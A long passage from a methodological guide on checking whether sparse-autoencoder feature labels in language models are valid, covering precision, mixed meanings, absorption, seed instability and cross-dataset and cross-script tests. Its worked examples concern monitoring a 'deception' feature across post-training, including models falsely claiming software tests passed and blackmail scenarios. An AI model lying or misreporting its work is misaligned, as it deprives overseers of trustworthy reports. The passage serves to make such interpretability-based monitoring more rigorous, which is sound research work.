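| Weak | 25% | 18 of 50 (36%) | 9.0% |
| Strong | 12% | 30 of 50 (60%) | 7.2% |
| Strongest | 3% | 48 of 50 (96%) | 2.9% |

The contributions add up to a precision of about 26%. Without the weights, 102 of the 200 texts match, and precision would appear to be 51%. If $W_h$ is a band's share of the firings, $\hat{p}_h$ is the share of its texts that match and $n_h$ is the number of texts, the standard error is

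$$\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat{p}_h(1-\hat{p}_h)}{n_h}}$$

This comes to 3.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 33%.

For a single unweighted share, such as recall, the Wilson interval works well even with small samples. With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

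If the feature fires on 70 of 100 texts with the concept, recall is probably between 60% and 78%. If all 20 texts in a sample match a label, the true share could still be as low as 84%. About 100 texts are enough to estimate a share to within 10 percentage points, and about 400 to within 5. Recall takes the most data to measure when a concept is rare. If the concept appears in 1% of passages, a random sample of 10,000 will contain only about 100 that have it.

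Near misses are worth the effort because random negatives are usually too easy. If a feature's only false alarms are on half of all sarcastic remarks, and these remarks make up 4% of passages without the concept, its false-alarm rate is 2%. A test on 50 random passages without the concept would then have a 36% chance of finding no false alarms. Near misses also reveal problems in the label's wording. Boggust and colleagues gave people with AI expertise a feature's label and asked for three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. One label described the phrase "expected to" and added that it indicates anticipation. A participant therefore offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss. It activated the feature strongly, so the feature responded to the words and the part about anticipation was wrong.

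If precision is too low, researchers can raise the threshold and count only strong firings. In the example above, the strongest band has a precision of 96%. But it contains only about 8 of the 268 firings, and 100 passages contain the concept, so recall would fall from 70% to about 8%.

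## Checking for mixed meanings and unstable dictionaries

A higher threshold removes weak firings that don't fit the label, but those firings may share a second meaning rather than being random errors. If they do, the feature has no single correct label. A concept can also be split across several features, and a second dictionary trained on the same data may not contain the labelled feature.

### Why a feature can have several meanings

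Researchers usually attribute mixed meanings to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02.

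Suppose each concept $j$ has a direction $\mathbf{f}_j$ of length 1 and is present with strength $a_j$, so that the activation is $\mathbf{x} = \sum_j a_j \mathbf{f}_j$. Reading off concept $i$ then gives

$$\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{f}_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from other concepts. If 100 others are present at strength 1, the interference is typically about 0.2, and concept $i$ is still detectable. If 2,000 others are present, it is about 0.9, roughly as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once.

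An SAE is supposed to recover the separate directions, but often does so imperfectly. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent analyses of this problem. Cui and colleagues show that SAEs cannot fully recover single-meaning features unless they are extremely sparse. Mencattini and colleagues show that forcing features to have one meaning makes the reconstruction less accurate and less sparse.

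A label written from the strongest firings can hide a second meaning that later accounts for the whole of a change. Suppose a feature fires at strength 20 on lies and at strength 3 on apologies such as "I'm sorry for the confusion". The 40 strongest excerpts all contain lies, so the labelling model writes "deception". Post-training then teaches the model to apologise more often, while the number of lies stays the same. These are the totals over 10,000 tokens:

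| Meaning | Strength | Firings before | Total before | Firings after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 20 | 10 | 200 | 10 | 200 |
| Apologies | 3 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 900 |
| Both | | 110 | 500 | 310 | 1,100 |

The feature's average strength rises from 0.05 to 0.11, and someone who trusts the label will conclude that deception has more than doubled. In general, if the feature fires for meaning $m$ on a share $r_m$ of tokens, with average strength $s_m$, its average over all tokens is

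$$\overline{f} = \sum_m r_m s_m$$

The label describes only one term of this sum, but a change in any term can change the average. The label's low precision would have been a warning here, since only 9% of the feature's firings before post-training were on lies. Counting only firings above strength 10 would solve the problem in this example, but not for a feature that fires strongly on both meanings.

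### Giving a feature several descriptions

One remedy is to label each meaning separately. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations and sort them by meaning into five clusters. A language model then labels each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. If the five labels are similar, the feature probably has one meaning. OpenAI's earlier work had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but its PRISM labels included numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

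They scored each label by the probability that a text written from it activates the feature more strongly than a control text does, so chance level is 0.5. FADE's clarity measure is similar.

| Features tested | Best of PRISM's five labels | Average of the five | Label from an older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
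| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best of five labels has an advantage over a single label because any of the five can score well by chance. When Kopf and colleagues shuffled the labels among GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. A fairer comparison for those neurons is therefore 0.85 against 0.65, which is still a clear gain.

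On SAE features, PRISM did no better than the older method. These features may have had fewer meanings to separate, since the five labels for a Gemma Scope feature were more alike than those for features of the other models. PRISM also selects excerpts by their average activation over 512 tokens, which seems poorly suited to a feature that fires on a single word. It could also miss a weak second meaning, like the apologies, because it samples only the top 1%.

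*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from explanations instead of excerpts. GPT-4o drafts explanations of a neuron and splits them into single conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups the similar ones. GPT-4o then rewrites one explanation per group for up to five rounds, guided by how well each version predicts the neuron's activations. Across the tested layers, neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 groups in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. The rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by roughly 0.05 to 0.10. But the study covers only neurons, and its main comparison, with the same method minus the rewriting, doesn't measure how much separating meanings helps.

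The number of groups can overstate the number of unrelated meanings. For one Llama neuron, the three descriptions were the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. The single label "town names, especially Rolla" might describe all three well.

### When one concept has several features

In the reverse case, called feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. For example, "mathematics" may become "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l.

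Splitting does little harm if people know about it, because they can add the related features together. But lists like those in Anthropic's system cards rank each feature separately. If a concept's total strength rises by 0.5 and ten features share the rise equally, each rises by only 0.05, so a feature for colons that rises by 0.1 will rank above all ten.

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature that seemed to fire on words starting with S. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. A separate feature for "short" fired instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from that feature, switching it off had no significant effect.

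The cause is the penalty on firing. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{c}$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "short" always involves both, so its activation is $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$. An SAE can represent this with two features at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. Or it can give the "short" feature the direction $(\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$ and fire it alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both reproduce the activation perfectly, so training favours the second, which has the lower penalty.

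The "starts with S" feature then has to be inactive on "short", and the encoder weights $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}$ achieve this. For other words that start with S, the activation includes $\mathbf{p}$ but not $\mathbf{c}$, so the weights give 1. For "short", they give $(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}) \cdot (\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}) = 1 - 1 = 0$.

Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with four known concepts. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, gives the example of a feature that fires on 95% of words starting with S but doesn't fire on an arbitrary 5%.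 The excerpts that activate such a feature most strongly would all fit the label, because the errors are in texts where it doesn't fire.

Deception features seem likely to be affected by absorption, because every lie is about something in particular. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for false claims that software tests passed, and this feature has absorbed the general "deception" feature in those cases. Post-training then changes what the model lies about but not how often it lies.

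| Per 1,000 responses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that tests passed | 4 | 12 |
| Other lies | 16 | 8 |
| All lies | 20 | 20 |
| Lies on which the "deception" feature fires | 16 | 8 |

If the "deception" feature fires half as often after training, a developer might report that training had halved deception. Splitting produces the same figures if the dictionary has one feature for false test reports and another, labeled "deception", for all other lies.

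### Training the dictionary again

The features an SAE learns also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights, and the SAEs learned different features. This variation comes from the SAEs and is separate from variation between training runs of the model being studied.

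Researchers paired up the features of two dictionaries to maximize total similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

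A label can fit a feature well even if another run of the same SAE training would not have produced that feature. For example, one feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865, but its similarity to its assigned partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

If a report lists ten features that changed during training and the sharing rate is 30%, we would expect about three to have counterparts in a second dictionary. The real number could well be higher, because averaging over tokens favours frequent features, which tend to be more stable. The sharing rate also depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more sharing among SAEs like the one Templeton and colleagues used than among TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token.

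Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. With only 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference. But in one type of SAE for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features had a close match in the reference dictionary, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. Anthropic's check that reconstruction error stayed stable across Sonnet 4.5's checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that a second dictionary would have produced the same list of features.

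### Comparing with random dictionaries

If a partly random dictionary scores as well as a fully trained SAE on the usual tests, those tests cannot show that the SAE has found the model's own concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Some directions occurred much more often than others, as concepts do in real text. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

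Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions on real models. One version had feature directions fixed at random values, another had encoder weights fixed at random values, and a "soft-frozen" one could adjust its directions only slightly from a random start. Labels for the soft-frozen version predicted where features fire with an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. In a test of how well a single feature identifies a known concept, such as a person's profession, the version with fixed random directions and the ordinary SAE both scored 0.70. Some features will match a concept by chance when there are tens of thousands to choose from.

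These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they may seem. "Slightly" here means that each direction in the soft-frozen version had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. That leaves room for a good deal of learning, and the encoder could learn freely. The two stricter versions did clearly worse on some tests. They accounted for about 60% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen version and 85% for ordinary SAEs of one type. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs.

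An even simpler control is a model that has learned nothing about language. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Labels for these features could still achieve high detection scores. Retraining the SAEs with other seeds exposed a problem that the scores had missed, because very few of the features reappeared, whereas many did for the real GPT-2.

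### How much instability matters

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely measure whether independent runs give the same features. If the features differ, other groups cannot replicate findings about them, and someone has to redo the labelling for every new dictionary. They add that consistency matters most when the training data are private, as with most commercial models, because outsiders cannot check the features against the data.

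To measure consistency, they pair the features of two dictionaries of size $n$ and average the cosine similarities, ignoring their signs:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(i,j)} |\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_j)|$$

They reached an average similarity of about 0.80 with TopK SAEs on a language model's activations, and concluded that the right design and training can make SAEs highly consistent. Features with higher consistency also had more similar labels. However, an average of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the features are shared, since it could result from 60% of the feature pairs having a similarity of 0.98 and the other 40% having 0.53.

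Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared across runs. In their main setting, 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5%. Switching off stable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features fired less often, and their labels more often described fragments of words.

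As a group, though, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. On a colour wheel, for example, one dictionary might have features for red, green and blue, and another for yellow, cyan and magenta. Both can describe every hue, but each feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared. In Gerasimov and colleagues' simulations, SAEs also found a shared region reliably but divided it differently in each run.

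This is a good reason not to dismiss unstable features as noise, but it doesn't show that their labels are valid. If training shifts a model's activations from red towards yellow, one dictionary will show a fall in red and the other a rise in yellow. Both results reflect a real change, but neither label describes it fully. The region in GPT-2 was also large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so a change within it could mean many things. And although unstable features had little effect on ordinary web text, a rare feature could still have a large effect at the few points that determine whether a model lies.

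Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They suppose that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features and uses only a few at a time. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries should then recover more of these features, starting with the most common. In their analogy, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could coin one word for the pair, but would then need a second word, meaning "without the sidewalk", to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient.

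The theory makes three predictions, which they tested with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features:

- **Features in small dictionaries should persist in larger ones.** About 70% of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 had counterparts in every larger dictionary.
- **Dictionaries trained on different text should share features.** Pairs of dictionaries shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data.
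- **General features lost through splitting should eventually return.** For categories such as places and species, recovery of both general and specific features was best in the two largest sizes, and some general features did disappear at medium sizes and come back.

The last result seems to conflict with the finding that larger dictionaries have more absorption. Peng and colleagues say that the sparsity must suit the data, which may explain part of the difference. They also studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, so the results may not carry over to chat models' activations at each token. Even if they do, the theory gives little assurance that a dictionary will recover a feature for a model's own deception, because dictionaries should recover common features first and such deception may be rare.

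### Checks for a labelled feature

People who want to rely on a labelled feature can run these checks:

1. Cluster the texts from the precision check by meaning, including those with weak firings, and label each cluster. Then calculate how much each cluster contributed to the change between checkpoints.
2. Look for sibling features that share the concept. Using texts that people have marked for the concept, train a simple classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. Chanin and colleagues count an extra feature as a sibling if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
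3. Look for absorption. Find texts where a classifier trained on the full activations detects the concept but all the siblings stay silent, and see which other features fire there. Then repeat the comparison between checkpoints, and count the concept as present whenever any of these features fires because of it.
4. Train at least one more dictionary with a different seed and look for a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A few repeats give only a rough estimate. If the feature reappears in five dictionaries out of five, its true rate of reappearance could still be as low as 57%.
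5. If the feature doesn't reappear, repeat the whole comparison with the new dictionary, and have someone label the features without knowing the first result. If deception really increased, other features related to deception should rise, even if none of them matches the original.
6. Repeat the comparison with a dictionary whose directions are fixed at random. If it also yields a "deception" feature with a good label score and a similar rise, the original result is weak evidence about deception.

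These checks don't take much compute for a small open model. Korznikov and colleagues trained each dictionary in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. For a closed model such as Claude, only the developer or someone else with access to the activations can run the checks. Anthropic's comparison for Sonnet 4.5 used a single dictionary.

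## Testing the label on the data where the claim is made

A feature can reappear in every dictionary and still have a label that fits only some kinds of text. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* points out that any labelling method based on activations requires choosing a dataset to collect them from. That dataset is usually general web text, whereas claims about training usually concern chats, logs of a model using tools, or invented test scenarios.

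### Why a good label can fail elsewhere

Suppose a feature fires on accounts of deception and also on messages about failed software checks. The label "deception" would be right for nearly all of the feature's activations on web text, where such messages are rare, but wrong for nearly all of them in agent logs, where the messages are common.

| Text | Firings on deception | Firings on failed checks | Precision of "deception" |
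|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 passages of web text | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10,000 passages of agent logs | 20 | 480 | 4% |

The feature works the same way in both. But if post-training teaches the model to run more software checks, someone who trusts the label may report that deception has increased.

Precision can also fall sharply when a feature has no second meaning, because it depends on how common the concept is. In "Measuring how well a label fits its feature", the feature for a rare concept had a precision of 26% when the concept was in one passage in 100. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would be about 80% if the concept were in one passage in 10, and about 3% if it were in one in 1,000. Precision measured on a test set full of lies is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary chats, where lies are rarer.

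The false-alarm rate may change as well. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) added typos to text and found that features for meaning fired spuriously in a middle layer of GPT-2 as the share of misspelt words rose. Agent logs contain other text unlike ordinary prose, such as file paths and truncated output, which could plausibly cause similar errors. Results can differ even between closely related test scenarios. In the Sonnet 4.5 comparison, "machine-generated text" ranked first on blackmail but was not in the top ten on financial crimes.

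### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), the study in which annotators found patterns even along random directions. For example, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in any one dataset seemed to share a simple concept, which could easily have become the neuron's label. But the concept was different in each of three datasets.

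"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrowness of common datasets, each of which covers only a small slice of possible English sentences. A global concept direction tracks an increase in the same concept for any text. A dataset-level direction does so only within a particular dataset, and a local direction does so only among sentences whose activations are close together.

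As a toy example, suppose a neuron's strength is the sum of how angry a text is, $a$, and how serious a crime it describes, $c$:

$$f = a + c$$

In a collection of forum posts that never mention crime, $c$ is always zero, so the neuron measures anger perfectly. In a collection of court records with a neutral tone, $a$ is always zero, so the neuron measures the seriousness of the crime. Each label is correct for its own dataset, but neither is correct for a chat in which an angry user asks about a burglary.

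Later work puts more of the blame on looking only at the strongest activations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the conflicting results to subtle polysemanticity, which the top examples from each dataset can hide. If so, looking at weaker activations too should help. EleutherAI does this by scoring labels on examples from every tenth of a feature's activation distribution and on 20 random texts where the feature doesn't fire.

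That is good practice, but it would not show that the neuron's label in the toy example is incomplete. Every forum post that activates the neuron, from the mildest to the angriest, fits the label "anger", and only text from another source would reveal what else it responds to.

A mixed corpus gives some protection against the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and the top examples for each neuron come from at least two of them. The paper argues that consistent behaviour is more meaningful in such a mixture, but concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

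Averages over mixed data can also mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* discusses an SAE feature that seemed important when a model completed sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Tests on all the sentences together supported this, but the activation patterns showed that the feature was important for only some of them. Separate results for each kind of text would have shown this clearly.

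### The same sentence in two scripts

The clearest way to test a label's range is to change the form of a text while keeping its meaning. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, did this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert one into the other without loss, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in script.

Karne used 300 professionally translated sentences from news, educational and travel texts. Each appeared in English, Russian, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic, and each version had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases. Native speakers checked them and corrected 4% of the English ones and 29% of the Serbian ones because they changed the meaning or sounded unnatural.

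The model was Gemma-3-27B, with dictionaries of 16,384 features per layer. To enter the test, a feature had to meet two conditions:

1. It fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. These differ in language, script and wording, so a feature that fires on both probably responds to the meaning.
2. Its Neuronpedia label described a topic or meaning. A language model sorted the labels and rejected those about things like spelling or formatting, which were 45% of the labels at layer 53.

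A miss is a case where such a feature did not fire on another version of the same sentence. These are the miss rates at the four layers with labels, out of 62 layers in all:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

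On unrelated sentences, the features at layer 53 were inactive about 95% of the time, so even in Serbian Cyrillic they clearly responded to something about the content. But they did so much less reliably than in English, and a reader couldn't tell that from a label like "political leaders".

The comparison between English and Serbian probably exaggerates the gap, because Karne chose features that had already fired on the English and Russian versions, which favours those languages. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither was used in the selection. At layer 53, the miss rate was 1.35 times as high in Cyrillic as in Latin, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48. Labels from a different model gave almost the same ratio.

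Karne suggests that features are most reliable on the forms of text that the model saw most often in training. Russian accounts for 6% to 7% of pages in a large web archive, and Serbian, mostly in Latin script, for less than 0.3%. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but the study didn't vary the training data, so other explanations remain possible.

A miss is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Karne recorded features only at the last token of each sentence, because averages and maxima over all tokens did not separate related from unrelated sentences as cleanly. A feature for Olympic athletes might fire on the word "skier" and be inactive by the full stop. A more general feature may also fire in place of the missing one. The label test covers only three languages and one family of models, though smaller Gemma models showed the same pattern.

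In a small check, Karne read 60 of the missed cases and found that 92% of the labels fitted the feature's top examples at least partly. But the labelled concept was present, even partly, in only 58% of the sentences that the feature had missed. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired in English and Russian, but not in Serbian, on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. In such cases, the feature departs from its label by firing in English, not by failing to fire in Serbian. The miss rates therefore can't be read as one minus the label's recall, because some misses come from features that respond to a concept unreliably and others from labels that describe only part of what the feature responds to.

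Either problem can distort a claim about training. Suppose a model lies in 4% of its responses both before and after post-training, and a "deception" feature misses lies at the rates found for layer 53. Before post-training, the model always replies in English. Afterwards, it replies in Cyrillic to Serbian users, who make up half the sample. The feature will detect 3.7 lies per 100 responses before and 3.2 after, so deception will seem to have fallen by about 15%.

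### Choosing what to average over

Even when a label fits the data, a researcher still has to summarize thousands of activations as one number, and the choice of method can determine the result. Suppose post-training makes responses four times as long, and a feature that fired on 2 tokens per response now fires on 4, always at strength 10. Its total activation per response doubles, its mean activation per token halves, and its maximum stays the same.

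| Measure | Before | After | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 100 | 400 | |
| Sum of strengths | 20 | 40 | Doubles |
| Average per token | 0.2 | 0.1 | Halves |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | None |

All these figures are correct, so the choice between them should depend on the claim. A lie is an event, so the share of responses with at least one strong firing describes it better than an average over tokens, although longer responses have more chances to contain one. Flattery may affect an entire answer, so an average over the turn (one message from the user or the model) is more suitable.

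Some claims have to be tested on whole conversations, with the turns in order. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes a 14-turn chat in which the model first refused, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. Averaging over that conversation would mix the refusals with the compliance and hide the change.

Averages over all tokens also give long conversations more weight. If 99 conversations have 100 tokens each and one has 9,900, that one conversation counts for half the result. Averaging within each conversation first gives them equal weight. (How pooling affected a study of concealment is a matter for "Deciding whether training caused the difference".)

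A label's test results should be reported separately for prompts and responses, because a feature may fire when a model reads about fraud but not when it commits fraud. The SAE may also reconstruct one kind of text better than the other. Der and colleagues found that SAEs trained only on the assistant's turns reconstructed users' turns 1.5 to 3 times worse. At one late layer, the error as a share of the activations' squared size was 0.088 on the assistant's turns and 0.272 on users' turns. Training on both kinds of turn reduced the error on users' turns to 0.101.

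### Properties of a whole answer

Some properties of an answer may not show up clearly at any single token. To find them, Der and colleagues average the model's activations $\mathbf{x}_t$ over all the tokens in a turn $T$, and train an SAE to reconstruct the average:

$$\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{x}_t$$

Averaging preserves what the tokens have in common. Suppose a property adds 0.1 to some signal at each of 400 tokens, and everything else adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. At one token, the noise is ten times as large as the property's contribution. In the average, the noise shrinks to $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, while the property still contributes 0.1. Averaging makes an event at a single token harder to detect, because it divides that event's contribution by 400.

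Der and colleagues trained turn-averaged and ordinary SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a large public collection of chats. In one chat, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answers 95. The correct answer is 88. The most active ordinary features have labels about digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged features include one labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". If post-training made a model less likely to give confident wrong answers, a comparison based on ordinary features might miss the change.

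This label needs testing too. The feature might respond to puzzles of this type, which a small model often gets wrong, whether or not the answer is correct. Changing 95 to 88 and checking whether the feature still activates would help test this.

Wider tests suggest that ordinary features are better for identifying a turn, while turn-averaged features describe it more completely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the labels of a turn's active features and tried to pick out that turn from ten candidates. It succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary features ranked by their maximum, 87% with ordinary features ranked by their sum, and 74% with turn-averaged features. But when it judged which list described a turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged features to the maximum-ranked ones in about 80% of comparisons. Anthropic's summary of the work in *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a similar figure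 of 77%.

Sonnet's preference for turn-averaged features disappeared when researchers supplied the beginning of its answer, although a smaller Claude model still preferred them in that format. Der and colleagues also chose their examples by hand to illustrate the contrast. The results are a good reason to try both kinds of feature, but they don't show that turn-averaged labels are more accurate.

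Researchers also can't get the same benefit by feeding average activations into an ordinary SAE. When Der and colleagues tried this, the reconstruction error was 0.355, compared with 0.097 for an SAE trained on averages. Averaging before computing a feature's strength can give a different result from averaging afterward, because the strength can't go below zero. If the weighted sum plus bias is 4 at one token and −4 at another, the feature's strengths are 4 and 0, which average 2. For the average activation, the weighted sum plus bias is 0, so the feature's strength is 0.

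Turn-averaged labels can also fail on new data. Der and colleagues ran their chat-trained SAE on documents about 150 times as long as the average training turn. It still found many of the right topics. But on a research paper about drawing grass in 3D scenes, one active feature was labeled "Video game mechanics, tips, and lore explanations". The feature presumably responded to something related to computer graphics, but its label described how that subject tends to come up in chats.

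### A procedure for the target data

These steps test an existing label on the data behind a claim:

1. Collect excerpts from that data across the full range of activation strengths. Take separate samples for each dataset, for prompts and responses, and for each checkpoint. Have a language model that hasn't seen the original label write a new one for each sample.
2. Compare the labels by applying them, since different wordings can mean the same thing. Measure the precision and recall of both labels on fresh texts from each sample, as in "Measuring how well a label fits its feature". In the example with agent logs, the new label would probably be "failed software checks", and nobody would mistake its rise for an increase in deception.
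3. Take texts that contain the concept and activate the feature, then rewrite them without changing the meaning. Reword some, translate others, and turn an email into a chat message or a log entry. People should confirm that the meaning is the same.
4. Compare the miss rates with two baselines. Simple rewording shows how often the feature misses even when little has changed, which matters because every text was chosen for activating it. Unrelated texts show how often it stays silent when the meaning is absent. With 100 texts in each group, a difference between miss rates of 7% and 26% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a modest test can detect a gap of that size.
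5. Make the opposite edit as well, and change the meaning with as few words as possible, as in the earlier example of the empty and the full safe.
6. State the range over which the label held. For example, a developer might report its precision and recall on the model's responses in English agent logs, explain that the figures count responses and not tokens, and add that nobody tested it on prompts, other languages or conversations of more than 2,000 tokens.

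## Checking that both checkpoints are measured alike

Precision and recall on agent logs describe a feature at one checkpoint. Anyone who compares two checkpoints also assumes that the same reading means the same thing in both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance and test for it when they compare groups of people. If a vocabulary test includes cricket terms, British pupils will probably outscore American pupils whose vocabulary is just as large, so the gap in scores doesn't show a gap in vocabulary.

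*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) quotes the definition that William Meredith gave in 1993. Let $X$ be the reading, $\xi$ the true amount of the construct, $g$ the group and $F$ the distribution of readings. Invariance means that

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

Both checkpoints are measured alike if, once we know how much of the construct is present, knowing which checkpoint a reading came from doesn't help us predict it. For a feature that either fires or doesn't, this means that its recall and its false-alarm rate (the share of places without the concept where it fires) must be the same at both checkpoints.

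A weaker form of invariance is enough for some comparisons. Suppose a feature's strength is $\nu + \lambda\xi$ plus noise, where $\xi$ is how deceptive the text is. Metric invariance requires the same $\lambda$ at both checkpoints but lets $\nu$ and the noise differ. If $\nu$ rises by 0.3 during training, every text scores 0.3 higher, so the checkpoints' average scores are not comparable. Researchers can still compare the gap between lies and matched truthful answers, because it doesn't depend on $\nu$. But if $\lambda$ rises from 2 to 3, the gap is misleading too, because it grows by half even when the texts are no more deceptive than before.

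### Two explanations for one rise

The feature for a rare concept in "Measuring how well a label fits its feature" had a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. With the concept in 1% of passages, it fired on 2.68% of them. Suppose that after post-training it fires on 3.67%. The feature may have become less selective, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Or the concept may have become more common and now appear in about 2.5% of passages. These are the counts for 10,000 passages:

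| | Before | After, with more false alarms | After, with more of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages with the concept | 100 | 100 | 246 |
| Correct firings | 70 | 70 | 172 |
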